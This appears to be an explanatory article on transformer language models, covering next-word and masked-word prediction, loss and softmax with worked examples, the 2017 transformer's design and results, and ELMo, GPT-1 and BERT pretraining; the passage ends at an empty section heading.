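# From translation and masked-word prediction to arithmetic, code and exam questions: transformer pretraining and the effects of scale

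## What a language model is and what it is trained to predict

The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017 for machine translation. From 2018 on, researchers trained transformers on large amounts of plain text, either to fill in hidden words or to predict the next word. Larger versions could also do arithmetic, write working code and answer exam questions, although nobody had trained them specifically for those tasks. Researchers have only partly answered why this happened, how much of it was due to size and whether it was predictable, and some of their disagreement is over what a few terms mean.

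All of these systems are language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next or, in masked-word models, to each word that might fill a gap.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word splits into several. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens for its masked-word model, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 50,257 for a family of next-word models.

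A network computes with numbers, so a lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a next-word model from OpenAI that uses 12,288. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 96 in GPT-3. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position using vectors at other positions, and further arithmetic transforms each vector on its own. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in the lookup table and the layers, and they are all that training changes. The smaller BERT has 110 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

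At the end, the network turns a vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(token i) = exp(score i) / Σ exp(score j)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum, about 7.49, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real model does the same over tens of thousands of tokens.

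To write text with such a model, a program picks a token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. Always picking the most probable token produces dull, repetitive text, so most systems pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after somewhat increasing the probabilities of the likelier tokens. As a result, the same model can answer the same question differently on two tries.

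### Loss, and how training lowers it

A model's loss measures how well it predicts. For a single prediction, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The exponential of the loss, called the perplexity, is more intuitive. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which is as bad as choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens.

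Researchers normally report the average loss over many tokens. This average cannot fall to zero because most sentences could reasonably continue in more than one way. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that formulas relating loss to model size often include a constant for this "irreducible" part. Loss also reflects progress that a test score can miss. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss on that token drops by 2.3 nats, but the model will still almost always give a wrong answer.

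Training starts from random parameters. A program computes the average loss on a batch of text, then works backward through the network to find, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. This calculation is called backpropagation. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. This method is called gradient descent.

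Suppose the text in the toy example continues with "all", which had a probability of 0.44 and so a loss of about 0.8. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. The slopes are therefore −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the others. Subtracting each slope from its score would raise the score for "all" and lower the others, which would increase the probability of "all" to 0.64 and reduce the loss to 0.45. Real training adjusts the parameters rather than the scores, and in far smaller steps, because the same parameters are used for every other sentence.

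The text itself supplies the correct answer at each position, so nobody needs to label it. This is why training sets can run to hundreds of billions of tokens.

### One sentence as two exercises

Among the sentences that Jurafsky and Martin use to show what word prediction could teach is "The square root of 4 is 2". If each word is one token, it yields exercises such as these:

| Exercise | Text the network can use | Token to predict |
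|---|---|---|
| Next word | The square | root |
| Next word | The square root of | 4 |
| Next word | The square root of 4 is | 2 |
| Masked word | The square root of ___ is 2 | 4 |
| Masked word | The ___ root of 4 is 2 | square |

In next-word prediction, the model predicts every word after the first, so the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2" gives it six predictions to make. These differ greatly in what they require. Hundreds of numbers could follow "The square root of", so even an excellent model will have a high loss there, but only "2" is correct after "The square root of 4 is". A model that gives "2" a high probability has either stored that fact or has some way of working it out, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

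In masked-word prediction, the model sees the text on both sides of the gap. When "2" is visible to the right, it determines the missing number, but the model must square 2 instead of taking a square root. Only the hidden tokens count toward the loss. BERT's training hid about 15% of tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin call the method inefficient for that reason.

Predicting the next word and predicting a masked word are the same exercise when the masked word is the last one, and Rogers and Luccioni (2023) point out in *Position* that next-word models could count as a special case of masked-word models. In practice, the two kinds of model differ in how easily they generate text. A next-word model can continue its own output indefinitely. Generating text with a BERT-style model is possible but, in Rogers and Luccioni's word, "tortuous", and people have mostly used such models to classify text.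 Most of the famous examples of models doing arithmetic, writing code and answering exam questions come from next-word models.

The word "mask" can also refer to a causal mask, which stops a next-word network from using later tokens to make its predictions. During training, the network receives the whole sentence at once and makes all six predictions in parallel. Without the mask, the position that has to predict "2" could use the "2" one place to its right. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes how the network replaces the scores for later positions with minus infinity before a softmax sets how much weight each position gives to the others. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. Unlike the masking that hides words, the causal mask leaves the text intact, and every token stays available to the positions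 after it.

BERT-style models have no causal mask, so they can use the words on both sides of a gap. Next-word prediction would be trivial for them because they could see the next word, so their training hides some of the words for them to predict. They are called "masked language models" after these hidden words, even though they have no causal mask.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and uses general text not chosen for any particular task. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained parameters on examples of a particular task or style. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task on labelled examples, only a few thousand for some tasks. Fine-tuning took much less computation than pretraining. Anyone starting from the pretrained model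 could reproduce all of their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised processor.

After pretraining, developers train current chatbots in at least two further stages, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on people's preferences between alternative answers. Both stages count as fine-tuning in the broad sense used here. A chatbot's success on a problem may or may not result from pretraining, so a claim about what text prediction achieves by itself needs evidence from a model that has not been fine-tuned.

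Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user writes an input whose natural continuation is the answer. For example, to find out whether a review is favourable, the user can give the model the review followed by "The sentiment of this sentence is" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". A zero-shot prompt contains only the question or instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds more, typically 10 to 100 in the tests that Brown and colleagues ran on GPT-3.

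The choice between a zero-shot and a few-shot prompt can change a model's score a lot. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On WebQuestions, another set, it scored 14.4% zero-shot and 41.5% few-shot. Comparing two models' scores therefore means little unless both models had the same kind of prompt.

In-context learning is a model's improvement from examples or instructions in its input. The term slightly overstates what happens, since the model's parameters do not change. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can still raise scores, which suggests that much of the benefit of examples comes from showing the model the task and the format of the answer.

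### Counting the cost of training

"Scale" covers three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A rule of thumb connects them:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward calculation takes about twice as many operations, so it adds four. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is 6 × 1.75×10¹¹ × 3×10¹¹, or about 3.1×10²³ operations. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need ten years. By the same method, Brown and colleagues put the larger BERT at 5.3×10²⁰ operations, close to 600 times fewer.

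The rule ignores part of the computation in attention, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10% of the total for the models they looked at. It also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Researchers differ on what to count as a parameter: Kaplan and colleagues left out the lookup table for tokens, while later work included it. That table makes up well under 1% of GPT-3 but about a fifth of the smaller BERT.

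Training compute can be increased by using a bigger model or by training on more tokens. RoBERTa-Large, a masked-word model with 355 million parameters, was trained on 2,000 billion tokens (counting repeats). The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is over seven times larger but was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the two took nearly the same compute. When someone reports that an ability appears "with scale", it therefore helps to know whether model size, training tokens or compute increased.

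### What "unplanned" can mean

People who describe an ability as unplanned, or "emergent", may mean that nobody explicitly trained the model for it, that the developers did not foresee it, or that smaller models lack it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) formally defined the third sense in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. A similarly titled survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that this definition is the most common in the academic literature. Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses of the word in research papers.

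A model may have an ability that it wasn't trained for, that nobody foresaw, or that smaller models lack, and evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, nobody trained GPT-3 to answer quiz questions, but the ability was not missing from small models, and scores rose smoothly from the smallest model to the largest. Nor was it unforeseen. Brown and colleagues ran the test because earlier work suggested that bigger models would do better.

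Addition with written-out working is nearly the opposite case, because smaller models did not benefit from it even when trained specifically to do it. In an experiment that Wei and colleagues review, researchers fine-tuned models to write down intermediate steps when adding eight-digit numbers, and the steps helped only models with about 40 million parameters or more.

Developers' failure to foresee an ability may reveal little about the model. For example, ChatGPT can produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves. This might surprise someone who thinks of it as a system for conversation, but the web is full of chess transcripts. Rogers and Luccioni remark that if such abilities come from the training data, training a large model becomes a very expensive way to discover what is on the web.

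"Not trained for explicitly" is a weaker claim than "absent from the training data". Web text contains questions with answers, translations and worked sums, though nobody put them there as lessons for a model. To show that a model had seen no such examples, one would have to search its training data for near matches as well as exact ones, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no study that had done this convincingly. They also quote a 2021 description of GPT-3's few-shot performance as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The first part is fair if it means that few-shot prompting was not a separate training objective. But Brown and colleagues write that they trained GPT-3 partly to test whether in-context learning would improve with size, which is hard to reconcile with "nor anticipated to arise".

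## 2014 to 2017: an architecture built for translation

In 2014, research groups began to build translators out of a single neural network trained on pairs of sentences, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Phrase-based systems, the standard until then, consisted of many small parts that engineers tuned separately. Nearly all the new networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time. This made them slow to train and, at first, often poor at long sentences. The transformer was a response to both problems.

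### Recurrent translation

After each word, a recurrent network updates a vector called the hidden state:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the vector for word t, h_{t−1} is the state after the previous word, and f is a function with learned parameters. Anything the network retains about the first word has to pass through every later state.

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated English into French with two recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, condensed an English sentence into a state of 8,000 numbers. The second, the decoder, started from that state and predicted each word of the translation from the state and the French words so far. The decoder was therefore a next-word model with the source sentence as extra input.

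In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) found that the quality of translations made from a fixed-size vector fell quickly as sentences grew longer. They suggested that the vector lacked the capacity for a long, complicated sentence. Sutskever and colleagues did well on long sentences, and credited this to feeding in the English words in reverse order, which puts the first English words right next to the first French words. Reversing the order raised their score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 25.9 to 30.6. They had no complete explanation, but the size of the gain suggests that distance between related words was an obstacle.

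BLEU, the dominant automatic score in machine translation, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For each length from one to four words, a program computes the share of word sequences in the machine's output that also occur in the human version. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root and lowers the result if the output is too short. Suppose the human translation is "The talks will resume next Monday" and the machine's is "The talks will resume on Monday". The shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, which gives a score of 54, even though many readers would accept either sentence. In practice, programs pool the counts over a test set, which has about 3,000 sentences in most of the experiments described here.

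Training was also slow. The network cannot compute h_50 before h_49, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in sequence, while graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they do many operations at once. Sutskever and colleagues split their network across eight GPUs, four for its four layers and four for the final softmax. Using eight GPUs instead of one raised the speed less than fourfold, from 1,700 to 6,300 words per second, and training still took about ten days.

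### Attention as an addition to recurrence

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, did away with the single vector. Their encoder makes two recurrent passes over the source sentence, one forward and one backward, and keeps a vector h_j for every source word j. Before the decoder produces output word i, a small neural network compares the decoder's current state with each h_j and gives each source word a score e_ij. A softmax turns the scores into weights α_ij, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the source vectors:

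c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The mechanism called attention gives every output word its own summary of the source sentence. Training adjusts the network that scores the source words together with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English word. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, it matched "zone" with "Area", skipping the first two words, and then worked backward through them.

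"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" compared networks with and without attention, trained on the same data for about the same time. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8. Without attention, scores dropped sharply on long sentences; with it, they showed no decline even at 50 words or more. In one long sentence, the network without attention turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated the phrase correctly. A standard phrase-based system still scored higher on the full test set, at 33.3. On sentences without unknown words, an attention network trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the phrase-based system.

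Attention requires computing a weight for every pair of source word and output word. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledged this drawback, which they thought tolerable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but a possible limitation for other tasks.

The encoder and decoder also remained recurrent, and the speed problem grew with the networks. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described a production system with eight recurrent layers each in the encoder and decoder. They ran the layers on separate GPUs, so that one layer could start on the first word while the layer below processed the second. A layer that combines a forward and a backward pass has to finish the sentence before the next layer can begin, so they used only one such layer, at the bottom. Training a basic English-French model took about six days on 96 GPUs. Britz, Goldie and colleagues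 (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, reported that training typically took days to weeks of GPU time, and used over 250,000 GPU hours to compare design choices.

### Attention without recurrence

The transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence. It applied attention between the words within a sentence, which is called self-attention, as well as between a sentence and its translation. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a blog post by the team member who had proposed self-attention, explains it with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to step through every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant. Self-attention compares the two words directly, in a single step.

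#### Embeddings and position signals

In the base version of the 2017 model, a token's vector from the lookup table, called its embedding, has 512 numbers. Attention by itself ignores word order, because a weighted average comes out the same however one shuffles its terms. The model therefore adds a second vector of 512 numbers to each embedding, which depends only on the token's position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

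PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Each pair of numbers in a position vector follows a wave. The fastest wave repeats about every 6 positions and the slowest takes tens of thousands. "Attention Is All You Need" gives two reasons for using waves. For any fixed distance k, the vector for the position k places further on is a linear function of the current position's vector, which might make relative distances easy to learn. Waves might also help the model handle sentences longer than any in its training. Learning the position vectors during training instead gave nearly identical results.

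#### Queries, keys and values

In self-attention, the model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much the second contributes to the first, and the value is what it contributes. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V, the whole operation is

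Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the number of components in a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and the softmax works along each row.

If a position has the query (1, 0), and three positions have the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the dot products are 2, 0 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives 1.41, 0 and 0.71, and the exponentials of these are 4.11, 1 and 2.03. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 7.14, gives weights of about 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28. If the values at the three positions are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), the output is 0.58 × (10, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 10) + 0.28 × (5, 5), or roughly (7.2, 2.8). The output is closest to the value at the position whose key matched best, but the other two values still affect it.

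Bahdanau and colleagues had computed their attention scores with a small neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* describes this method and dot products as similar in theoretical computational complexity, but dot products are much faster in practice because they can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code.

Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a range where training works. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The 2017 model has d_k = 64, so dot products would typically be around 8 in size. If two positions have scores that differ by 8, the softmax gives them weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Its slope there, p(1 − p), is about 0.0003, which is too small for gradient descent to make much progress. After division by √64 = 8, the scores differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the slope is about 0.2.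 "Attention Is All You Need" offers this only as a suspected reason why unscaled dot products did worse for large d_k.

#### Multiple heads

A single set of attention weights gives each position one average, which blurs together information from different places. The transformer therefore runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works with 64 components instead of 512, so eight small heads require about as much computation as one large one. The model joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Compared with eight heads, BLEU was 0.9 lower with a single head and 0.4 lower with 32.

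Some attention heads have a recognisable function. Uszkoreit gives an example using two English sentences, where "it" refers to an animal in the first and a street in the second. The correct French pronoun depends on which noun "it" refers to, and the head's weights shift from the animal to the street between the two sentences. The example is hand-picked, so it doesn't show that most heads are this easy to interpret.

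#### Feed-forward layers and residual connections

After attention, a small two-layer network transforms the vector at each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward network in each encoder layer expands 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result back to 512. It holds about two-thirds of the layer's parameters.

Each part has a residual connection, which adds the part's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Layer normalisation then adjusts the resulting numbers to a standard mean and spread. Residual connections were already in use, and Wu and colleagues had found that without them, their recurrent network worked well with up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly with more than eight.

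#### Encoder, decoder and cross-attention

The encoder is a stack of six such layers and processes the whole source sentence. The decoder also has six layers, but its self-attention has the causal mask described earlier, and each layer has an additional attention step, now usually called cross-attention. In this step, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. Like the 2014 mechanism, cross-attention connects each output word to the whole source sentence.

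Like other next-word models, the decoder makes all its predictions in parallel during training but produces one token at a time when generating text. Later models often kept only half of the design. BERT uses only the encoder, and the GPT models use only the decoder, without its cross-attention.

### Why the design could grow

*Attention Is All You Need* compares self-attention with other types of layer for a sequence of n tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers. The comparison gives rates of growth and omits constant factors.

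| Type of layer | Operations per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolutional, width k | k · n · d² | constant | log_k n |
| Self-attention limited to r neighbours | r · n · d | constant | n / r |

A convolutional layer combines each position with a few neighbours, so distant words connect only through a stack of layers. Longer paths make dependencies harder to learn because the training signal has to cross more steps. Self-attention has the shortest paths, and it doesn't need more sequential steps for a longer sentence. For n = 50 tokens and d = 512, it also needs fewer operations than recurrence, about 1.3 million against 13 million by the formulas in the table. The two need the same number when n equals d, and self-attention needs more for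 longer sentences, since doubling the length quadruples its operations.

A year later, in *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) tested how much adding GPUs would speed up training. Their version of the larger transformer reached a set level of loss in 311 minutes on 8 GPUs and in 32 minutes on 128, so 16 times the hardware made training nearly ten times faster. Full training took 85 minutes on 128 GPUs and gave an English-German score of 29.3, a record at the time. Some of the speed came from methods that did not depend on the architecture. Ott and colleagues gave each GPU a copy of the model and different sentences, which also works for recurrent networks, and they used lower-precision arithmetic and much larger batches. The transformer added to the speed by letting each GPU process all the words of its sentences in parallel.

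### The 2017 results

"Attention Is All You Need" reports training transformers on 4.5 million English-German and 36 million English-French sentence pairs. Training on one machine with eight GPUs took 12 hours for the base model (65 million parameters) and 3.5 days for the "big" model (213 million). The table compares their scores and estimated training compute with those of Google's recurrent system and ConvS2S, a convolutional system. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

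| System | BLEU, English-German | BLEU, English-French | Operations, English-German | Operations, English-French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3×10¹⁹ | 1.4×10²⁰ |
| The same, ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8×10²⁰ | 1.1×10²¹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6×10¹⁸ | 1.5×10²⁰ |
| The same, ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7×10¹⁹ | 1.2×10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3×10¹⁸ | 3.3×10¹⁸ |
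| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3×10¹⁹ | 2.3×10¹⁹ |

For German, even the base model beat every earlier system, with about a third of the compute of a single ConvS2S network. For French, the base model fell short of its rivals, but the big model roughly matched or beat the best ensemble with about a fiftieth of the compute. The compute figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU type. Errors in the assumed speeds are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap.

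The BLEU scores call for more caution because they depend on how the text is split and cleaned. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the same translations under several common settings and found differences of up to 1.8 points. Post could not determine exactly which settings the transformer paper had used. For English-German, his scores for one system varied by 0.8 points, or by 1.4 when he also included scores that ignored capital letters. The big transformer's lead over the best ensemble was larger, at 2.0 points. However, its training data may have differed slightly from its rivals', since Ott and colleagues report that it came from the 2016 edition of the same translation competition, not the 2014 one.

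The French lead is much less secure. The abstract and results table give 41.8, but the text of the paper gives 41.0, the figure Ott and colleagues cite. At 41.0, the transformer would still be the best single model but would score just below both ensembles. Ott and colleagues' own French result dropped from 43.2 to 41.4 when they switched to Post's standardised scoring program. The large reduction in training computation is therefore a firmer result than the half-point lead.

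"Attention Is All You Need" also includes a small experiment on model size. On a separate set of English-German sentences, the base model had a BLEU score of 25.8. Cutting it from six layers to two lowered the score to 23.7, and halving the width of its vectors lowered it to 24.5. The big model reached 26.4, although it also trained for three times as many steps. The paper reported that bigger models were better, "as expected", but increasing the number of layers from six to eight lowered BLEU to 25.5, even though the model predicted slightly better (perplexity fell from 4.92 to 4.88).

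More data had mixed effects too. Ott and colleagues added over 100 million sentence pairs from a noisy web collection for each language. The German score rose from 29.3 to 29.8, but the French score fell from 43.2 to 42.1.

All of this was tiny by later standards. GPT-3, three years afterwards, took more than 13,000 times the training compute of the big transformer.

### What the authors expected

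"Attention Is All You Need" also tested whether the transformer was useful beyond translation by applying it to constituency parsing, which means dividing a sentence into nested phrases. The output has to obey strict structural rules and is much longer than the input, and recurrent encoder-decoders had done poorly at the task when training data was scarce. A four-layer transformer, with little adaptation to the task, was trained on about 40,000 parsed newspaper sentences and scored 91.3 on F1, a measure of how well the predicted phrases match the correct ones. With 17 million more sentences, most of them parsed by machine, it scored 92.7. The best specialised parser scored 93.3. The paper states that only this parser did better than the transformer, but its results table also lists a model with 93.0.

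The experiment showed that the architecture could handle more than translation, but not that a single trained model could. The parser was a new network trained on parsed sentences, and it used nothing from the translation model.

The plans in the paper's conclusion are similar. The authors wanted to apply the transformer to other tasks and to images, audio and video, to restrict attention to nearby positions for very long inputs, and to make generation less sequential. Uszkoreit's post reports that work on images and video had already begun. The paper does not mention arithmetic, and it mentions question answering only when describing earlier networks. Sutskever and colleagues had noted in 2014 that question answering, like translation, maps one sequence of words to another, so researchers already saw it as a possible use for translation-style networks. But that approach required training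 on questions paired with answers, and nothing in the 2017 paper suggests that a transformer trained only on ordinary text might answer questions or add numbers.

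## 2018 and 2019: training by filling in hidden words

The 2017 transformer learned to translate from pairs of sentences, which are much scarcer than plain text because people have translated only a small part of what they write. Training exercises can also be made from plain text alone. One such exercise, filling in hidden words, dates from 1953, when a communications researcher used it to measure how hard a text is to read.

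### From the cloze test to GPT-1

Taylor (1953), in *Cloze Procedure*, proposed deleting words from a passage and asking people to restore them. Given "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", almost everyone writes "ducks". The readability formulas of the time counted features such as sentence length, while Taylor's test measured how well readers could predict the writer's words. Špetla and Foltýnek (2026), in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, describe the usual form, in which the tester removes every fifth, seventh or twelfth word from a passage of around 300 words and gives credit only for the original word. Hermann Ebbinghaus had used a similar exercise in 1897 to test intellectual ability.

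Researchers soon disagreed about what the test measures. John Carroll argued in 1971 that scores depended on the words right around the gap, and that people could fill gaps even in meaningless text if the grammar gave them enough clues. Špetla and Foltýnek found at least 16 studies of whether people also use clues from other sentences, and all but three concluded that they do. The same uncertainty applies to a network that fills gaps, because some gaps require knowledge of a fact but many others can be filled using grammar alone.

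By the mid-2010s, most language systems started from pretrained word vectors, which placed words that occur together close to each other. Each word had a single vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) gives "bank" as an example of a word that should have a different vector for each sense.

ELMo, from Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, computed a new vector for each occurrence of a word. It used two recurrent language models, which the team trained together on about 30 million sentences. One ran forward and predicted the next word, and the other ran backward and predicted the previous one. The vector for word k was a weighted sum over the layers:

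ELMo_k = γ Σ_j s_j h_{k,j}

Here h_{k,j} joins the forward and backward states for word k at layer j, the weights s_j add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Each task had its own weights and γ, learned from that task's labelled examples. A separate network built for the task then used the ELMo vector alongside the ordinary word vector, while the two language models' parameters stayed fixed.

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing systems for six tasks and set a record on each. One of the tasks was SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a stretch of the paragraph. ELMo raised the system's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, from 81.1 to 85.8. Other researchers had earlier added context-dependent vectors from the encoder of a translation network to a different SQuAD system and gained 1.8 points.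 The two gains are only loosely comparable because the baselines differ. The supply of translated text also limited the translation approach.

With ELMo, engineers still had to design a network for each task. In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues removed most of that work in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a transformer decoder on next-word prediction over about 800 million words from books. They then fine-tuned all of its parameters for each task, training only a small output layer from scratch. This model, now known as GPT-1, scored 72.8 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks on which the previous best was 68.9.

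Radford and colleagues also tried the model on some tasks before fine-tuning. For example, to classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was more probable as the next word. Scores on such tests rose steadily during pretraining. This was a side experiment in 2018, and the main results all came from fine-tuned copies.

### Why reading in both directions requires gaps

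GPT-1 has a causal mask, so its vector for "bank" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" cannot reflect the word "river". ELMo's backward model does use "river", but it runs separately from the forward model, and ELMo joins only their finished states. Devlin and colleagues at Google wanted every layer to combine context from both sides of a word.

Removing the causal mask from a next-word model would not work, because each word could then indirectly "see itself", as the BERT paper puts it. Suppose a two-layer network has to predict "root" in "The square root of 4 is 2", and the position of "root" is blocked from using its own token. In the first layer, the position of "of" can use all the other words, including "root", so its vector carries information about "root". In the second layer, the position of "root" uses that vector to recover the answer. Training would reward this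 copying, and the network would learn little else.

A one-directional network avoids the problem because the vectors to the left of a word contain no information about that word. Devlin and colleagues instead removed the word from the input, as Taylor had done. If "root" is missing, no layer can pass it along, so the network can use everything else in the sentence to predict it.

### BERT's recipe

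For each training sequence, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random as prediction targets. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random token from the vocabulary, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In a sequence of 512 tokens, that gives about 77 targets, of which about 61 are hidden, 8 are random and 8 are unchanged. The network has to predict the original token at all 77 positions.

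Devlin and colleagues used this mix because the mask token never occurs in the text of real tasks. A network trained to produce useful vectors only at mask tokens might produce poor ones for ordinary words. With the mix, "my dog is hairy" sometimes becomes "my dog is apple" and sometimes stays unchanged. Nothing in the input shows which visible words are targets, so the network has to produce a good vector for every one. Random replacements affect only 1.5% of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues thought too few to do harm.

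The mix made little difference after fine-tuning. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, accuracy was 84.2% with the mix and 84.3% when the program hid every target. The difference was larger when the researchers froze BERT and used its vectors as features, as in ELMo. F1 for finding names in news text was then 94.9 with the mix and 94.0 without it.

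BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction, to prepare it for tasks that involve two texts, such as a question and a passage. Each training input consisted of two stretches of text, A and B. Half of the time B followed A in the original text, and otherwise it came from a random place in the collection. The network had to predict which was the case from the vector of a special token at the start of the input, and it reached 97 to 98% accuracy.

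BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of text, 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia and 800 million from the same books that GPT-1 had used. The team gave the smaller model, BERT-Base, 110 million parameters to match GPT-1. BERT-Large has 340 million parameters and 24 layers, and represents each token with 1,024 numbers. Each model took four days to train, BERT-Base on 16 of Google's TPU chips and BERT-Large on 64.

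### From filling gaps to answering questions

To turn BERT into a question answerer for SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues put the question and the passage into one input and added just two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. If T_i is BERT's final vector for token i of the passage, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(start = i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j)

and the probability for the end has the same form with E in place of S. Fine-tuning adjusts S, E and all of BERT's own parameters to make the correct start and end more probable. At test time, a program picks the stretch from i to j with the highest total S · T_i + E · T_j, where j may not come before i.

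Suppose the question is "When did the museum open?" and the passage contains "opened in 1923 after a delay". The start scores are 1 for "in" and 4 for "1923", and "1923" has the best end score, 3.5. Adding the start and end scores gives 4.5 for "in 1923" and 7.5 for "1923" alone, so the system answers "1923". BERT can only select words from the passage, and this version selects some even if the passage lacks the answer.

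On the SQuAD test, a single BERT-Large scored 91.8 F1 and an ensemble of seven scored 93.2, compared with 85.8 for the ELMo system and 91.2 for humans. Both BERT systems had first been fine-tuned on another question set, which improved their scores only slightly. A harder version, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the passage does not answer. The fine-tuned model could mark a question as unanswerable by selecting the special token at the start of the input. BERT-Large scored 83.1 on this version, five points more than any earlier system but still below the human score of 89.5.

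### How much came from the reading direction

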